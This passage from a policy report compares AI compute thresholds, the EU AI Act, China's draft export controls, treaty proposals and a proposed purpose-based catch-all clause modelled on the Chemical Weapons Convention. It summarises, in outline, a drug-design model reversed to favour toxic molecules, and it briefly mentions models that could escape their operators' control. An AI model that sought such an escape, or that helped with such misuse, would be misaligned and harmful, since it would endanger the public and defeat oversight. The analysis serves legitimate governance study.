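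Some dangerous models are small. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes one. A small American company had software that proposed new drug molecules and penalised toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its researchers reversed the penalty so that the software favoured toxic molecules. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their target, including the nerve agent VX. A predicted molecule is still a long way from a weapon, since somebody has to make it. The US order of October 2023 set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but even a threshold that low would be far too high to cover this software.

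These problems are all reasons to lower the threshold, but ordinary progress in the industry is a reason to raise it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled roughly every six months, and that one group of researchers recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. Raising it would spare more ordinary developers but leave more room for the problems described above. Ansari adds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent way to check the figures developers report.

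### The EU's power to designate a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards the total. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception.

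The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's number of weights, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

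The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold. Its power to do so only took effect in August 2025, and it could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Any designation should become public eventually, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

Like an "is informed" letter, designation imposes a duty through an official decision about one company, regardless of what that company knew. Designation has better safeguards, since the Commission works from published criteria and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. But the criteria in the annex cover a model's capabilities and how many people it reaches, not its intended use. A private model that one customer ordered for a single attack would score low on reach. The drug-design software would not be covered at all, because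 it is not a general-purpose model.

Fine-tuning causes a separate difficulty. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which few fine-tuners would approach. Those below the threshold are generally exempt whether they adapt a model for customer service, as thousands of small companies do, or for extortion.

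### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Most of the entries have technical indicators, according to the commerce ministry's answers published by the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

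*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the core technology of a large model would need a licence under the draft if training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The ranking test is a sensible addition because it will still work after better algorithms have made the other two thresholds obsolete. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, meets the ranking test but not the parameter test, although the draft exempts it because DeepSeek has published the weights. A small specialised model would meet none of these tests.

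Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) have their own indicators, such as coordinating at least 60 agents at once or handling at least 200 outside tools, each at a set level of accuracy. Another group of indicators covers making fast decisions in changing conditions and playing standard games better than 90% of humans. By Rong's reading, this group may cover the engines behind programs that play *StarCraft II*.

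One clause in the draft does depend on use. It prohibits the export of high-performance agents "specially or mainly" for critical national information infrastructure, defence or core government work. 玉渊谭天's commentary *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) concludes that how strictly the government controls a technology depends on where and for whom it is used. However, an agent counts as high-performance only if it meets the indicators that already make it restricted. The clause therefore turns a licence requirement into a ban, but it is not a catch-all because it does not cover agents below the indicators. Its wording also seems to concern systems built for China's own sensitive institutions more than what a foreign buyer plans to do.

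China's draft export controls prohibit exporting large models trained on the country's "core" data and restrict exporting those trained on "important" data. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an industry researcher says this treatment reflects "the integration of regulation with end-use". The example doesn't really support that, because the draft distinguishes models by their training data rather than their end use.

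Two entries in the draft come closer to a rule about purpose. One prohibits exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the other restricts AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Both describe what the technology does, which is much easier to establish than a customer's intentions.

Exporters must register transfers of the proposed technologies until a final version takes effect, and must judge for themselves whether a technology is covered. The commerce ministry can require registration for other kinds of transfer, but it cannot use this power to add new technologies. The draft covers installing a restricted model on computers abroad, but not access over the internet through an app or programming interface.

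China has less need for a new catch-all because Article 12 of its Export Control Law already covers unlisted technology and services. If a Chinese company knew that a foreign group wanted a small model to design nerve agents, it would probably need a licence under Article 12 even if the control list didn't cover the model.

### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers toxic chemicals whether or not they are on its list. Article II defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals and their precursors, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and some law enforcement. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The criterion applies to developing, making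 and stockpiling a weapon as well as transferring one.

The convention also has three schedules of named chemicals, which mainly determine what states must declare and where inspectors go, but also restrict production and trade in some cases. A chemical not on the schedules can still be a chemical weapon. Chlorine, for example, is unscheduled because waterworks and factories use it in enormous amounts, but it is still illegal to drop a cylinder of it on a town.

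The criterion also keeps the convention from going out of date. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, one of a family that the schedules did not list. The attack still counted as a use of chemical weapons under the convention. Member states agreed to add these agents to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. If the convention had banned only the listed chemicals, Novichok agents would have been lawful until then.

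The words about types and quantities make the purpose partly observable. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both some inks and mustard gas. An ink factory has an obvious reason to order a few drums, but not several hundred tonnes. Inspectors can compare the factory's stock with its output without knowing its manager's intentions.

AI laws mostly use thresholds to define what they regulate, so they don't apply to models below those thresholds. An agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would ban certain kinds of training outright and use thresholds to decide which data centres inspectors visit. Such a ban probably already exists for one kind of training. The convention forbids helping anyone, in any way, to do what it prohibits, so it very likely covers a company that knowingly trains a model to help somebody produce a nerve agent, however few chips the company uses.

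### What the treaty proposals count

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification and do not specify the threshold. The other four, all in their 2025 versions, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

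| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing speed (operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for later training of an existing model | 10<sup>22</sup> | Monitoring above the speed of 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Licence above 10<sup>17</sup>, ban above 10<sup>19</sup> |
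| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | Licence above 10<sup>18</sup>, ban above 10<sup>20</sup> |

The amounts of training compute at which the bans start differ by a factor of a thousand. DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would have been illegal under Scher and colleagues' agreement, but would not have needed a training licence under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposals unless the chips were too fast.

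None of the eight proposals appears to contain a catch-all. Koopmanschap and Barten sort their policies into about three dozen categories, none of which requires a licence or a report because of what a small training run is for. The closest provision is in *A Narrow Path*, which would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however few operations they use. This would deal with much of the fine-tuning problem, but the requirement depends on the increase in capabilities, so it would apply equally to a hospital's model and an extortionist's. Scher and colleagues aim to forbid a result, superintelligence, which is closer to the chemical ban, but hardly anybody training a small model to attack a power grid would be trying to build superintelligence.

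Several proposals contain parts from which somebody could build a catch-all. Two would make computing providers identify their customers, and five would protect whistleblowers.

A very low threshold could achieve some of what a catch-all does. Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100s, which fill two standard servers, would bring practically every serious training run under monitoring. But the servers would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, mainly from its cooling equipment, and that detection gets much worse below this. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because very few companies make the essential parts. Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI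 could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner.

### A catch-all clause for training

The clause in the following table was assembled for this report from older export controls and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nobody has proposed it in this form.

| Part | Rule | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden purposes | No training or modifying of a model to help make WMD or to attack essential civilian services. Data, tools and scale must be consistent with the stated purpose | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article II |
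| Who must know | The developer, if it has grounds for suspecting such a purpose; suppliers of chips, computing power, weights or data, if they are aware of a high probability | EU Article 4(3); American "knowledge" |
| Duty to report | Pause the work and tell the national authority, which must answer within ten working days | EU Article 4(2), with a deadline |
| Notice | The authority can require a licence for a named run, customer or kind of training, and must publish its legal grounds within 30 days | "Is informed" letters |
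| Consultation | The authority tells the other parties, which consult it before allowing essentially the same run | "No undercut" promises |
| Expiry | A notice about a kind of training lapses after a year unless the parties turn it into a listed threshold | The American holding category 0Y521 |

The two standards of knowledge differ because the developer has far more information than the data centre's operator. The developer chose the training data and agreed with the customer on what the model should do, whereas the operator sees a payment and some network traffic.

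The forbidden purposes do not include "military use." A national law can treat training for a rival's army as dangerous, as the American rules do, but a treaty that included both countries would need a narrower definition, limited to what all its members are willing to give up.

The last row is meant to keep an emergency power from becoming permanent. Items in the American holding category normally lose their special control after a year unless BIS extends it or moves them to a permanent entry. Under the proposed clause, a notice about one customer could last longer, because a threshold cannot single out a particular dishonest consultancy.

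Consider a run that the clause ought to stop. A software company in Prague with 40 employees rents 100 H100s in Johor for 20 days. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on recorded attacks against the control systems of electrical substations. The customer, a consultancy in Vienna, says that it tests power companies' defences. In fact it works for a foreign army unit that wants to black out a neighbouring country's cities. At 40% utilisation the run takes

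$$100 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 1.73 \times 10^{6} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{22}$$

operations, which is about 150 times less than the EU's threshold. The chips run at 9.9 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, just under the level at which Miotti and colleagues would require a licence. They are also well below the American limit of 12,000,000 on aggregate performance. Scher and colleagues' agreement would monitor the run but not ban it.

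The company in Prague is the most likely to notice something suspicious. Recorded attacks are consistent with testing defences, but the consultancy also wants the model to erase its traces and work without an internet connection, and it won't name a single power company among its clients. These facts are probably enough for "grounds for suspecting". They might not meet the American standard, awareness of a high probability, so a clause using that standard could let the work go ahead.

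If the company reports on the third day, the authority's ten working days could run until the seventeenth, which would be too late without the pause. Pausing a training run costs less than delaying most goods, because the company can save the half-trained model, hand back the chips and resume later. A shipment of steel held at sea, by contrast, costs money every day.

A dishonest company would not report anything, and the data centre in Johor would have no reason to. The clause then works only if an intelligence agency knows who the consultancy's client is and its government tells the Czech and Malaysian authorities. Even if their notices arrive on day 12 and the data centre stops the run, the company may have downloaded the partly trained weights the night before. It would need only another eight days on 100 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres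 worldwide are big enough to supply them. Governments would have to circulate the names of the company and the consultancy within hours, which is faster than the older regimes have ever worked.

The parties would then have a year to write a list entry. A compute threshold looks hopeless, since any threshold below 6.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations would cover a great many harmless fine-tuning runs. It would be much more useful to list a kind of data, such as large collections of recorded attacks on industrial control systems, or a test result, such as taking over a simulated substation without human help. If the parties couldn't agree, the notice would lapse and the general ban would remain, along with the problem of proving purpose.

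So the clause stops this run if the company is honest or if intelligence about it is good and arrives quickly. Export catch-alls have had about the same success with aluminium tube and inverters. The case for having the clause anyway is that no threshold on computation can separate this run from the fine-tuning that companies do every day.

### Danger before any transfer

Export catch-alls apply when something is transferred. A laboratory that trains a model on its own chips, with its own staff, may transfer nothing until the model is finished, and by then the model could have been stolen or have done damage in testing. A catch-all clause can instead cover the training itself, as the chemical weapons ban covers development and production. At least in principle, this works for a laboratory with a forbidden purpose. The laboratory is unlikely to report itself, so a duty to report would matter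 mostly to its employees, who would have a legal reason to speak up and would need protection when they did.

The reply doesn't work for accidents. A developer who only wants to build a good programming assistant may still produce a model that can break into banks or escape its operators' control. In that case, nobody had a forbidden purpose for the developer to know about or report. A duty to report dangerous abilities as soon as the developer finds them would help, but that is a safety-testing rule. A purpose-based clause can't replace such rules, and it is the wrong tool for some of the most serious risks from AI.

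### One model, many uses

A general-purpose model can write poems, contracts and possibly malware. A clause that applies whenever a model *could* serve a forbidden purpose therefore covers every capable model, but if the clause requires that the model *will* do so, a developer can almost always deny knowing that. The wording of section 744.22, which covers items intended "in part" for a forbidden use, helps with this problem, but a developer starting a large training run may not have an identifiable customer.

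Thresholds work best for the largest general-purpose training runs, which need thousands of chips and months of work and exceed every threshold in the treaty proposals. A model's purpose becomes clearer later, when somebody fine-tunes it on particular data for a particular client, but fine-tuning uses too few operations to reach a threshold. A threshold for the initial training and a catch-all for fine-tuning would leave fewer gaps than either alone. Together they would still miss a general model that is dangerous without any fine-tuning and takes too little compute to reach the threshold, and this gap will keep widening as better algorithms reduce the compute that training needs.

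### Exempt armies and unverifiable knowledge

Governments tend to restrict other countries' military AI but not their own. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. China's draft would stop companies from exporting advanced defence agents without limiting what the Chinese army builds. If a treaty also exempted each country's own military, the army unit behind the run in Prague could train the model in its own data centre without breaking any rule.

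The chemical convention avoided this by binding every member's military. Its members gave up the weapons, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. States might accept an equal ban on training models to help make biological weapons, since nearly all of them have already renounced those weapons. They are much less likely to accept one on training models for cyberattacks or intelligence analysis. Leaving military intelligence to national law and agreements among allies seems more honest than putting it in a treaty with an exemption for every member, though it leaves a large part of the problem outside the treaty.

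Verification is even harder, because an inspector can count the chips in a known building but can't tell what a manager is thinking. Software can help a little. Ansari describes classifiers that use signs such as power consumption and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other computing, with 95% accuracy in data centres that cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers also detect only that training is taking place, so training on records of attacks on a substation would look much like training on records of customer complaints.

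Defenders of a catch-all clause can point to the test of types and quantities, which depends on data, tools and scale rather than on beliefs. Inspectors with access to the training data could have seen that the Prague model was learning to erase its traces. Companies will resist giving foreign inspectors that access, for good commercial reasons, and governments will suspect spying. The chemical convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so. Still, counting chips is not a reliable alternative when the hardware fits in a shipping container. A duty to report, placed on people who might know something, produces some information from sites that inspectors will never find.

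### Control over the notices

A government with a broad power to stop training could use it to punish a company or bargain with a rival. The United States sent its June letter to Anthropic during a separate dispute with the company, and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade truce. The temptation to misuse such a power would be stronger in a treaty. A government whose laboratories had fallen behind could send the other parties warnings about dangerous training in the leading country, and nobody outside its intelligence services could check those warnings.

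Publishing the legal grounds and letting notices expire would limit this. So would allowing appeals to somebody other than the agency that issued the notice, which American law does not do. A treaty could also require a second government to review the evidence after 30 days and agree that the notice should continue. Each of these safeguards has drawbacks. Governments share less intelligence if more people will see it, and a second government may refuse consent for its own reasons. An agency that expects to lose an appeal may also fail to send a notice that it should send.

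The safeguards fit some notices better than others. A notice that stops one customer's 20-day run does limited harm if it is wrong, and secrecy may be necessary to keep the customer from moving. An order that withdraws a model from everyone, or forbids a whole kind of training, harms thousands of people who have done nothing suspicious. A week's delay to get a second opinion would often be worth it for such orders.
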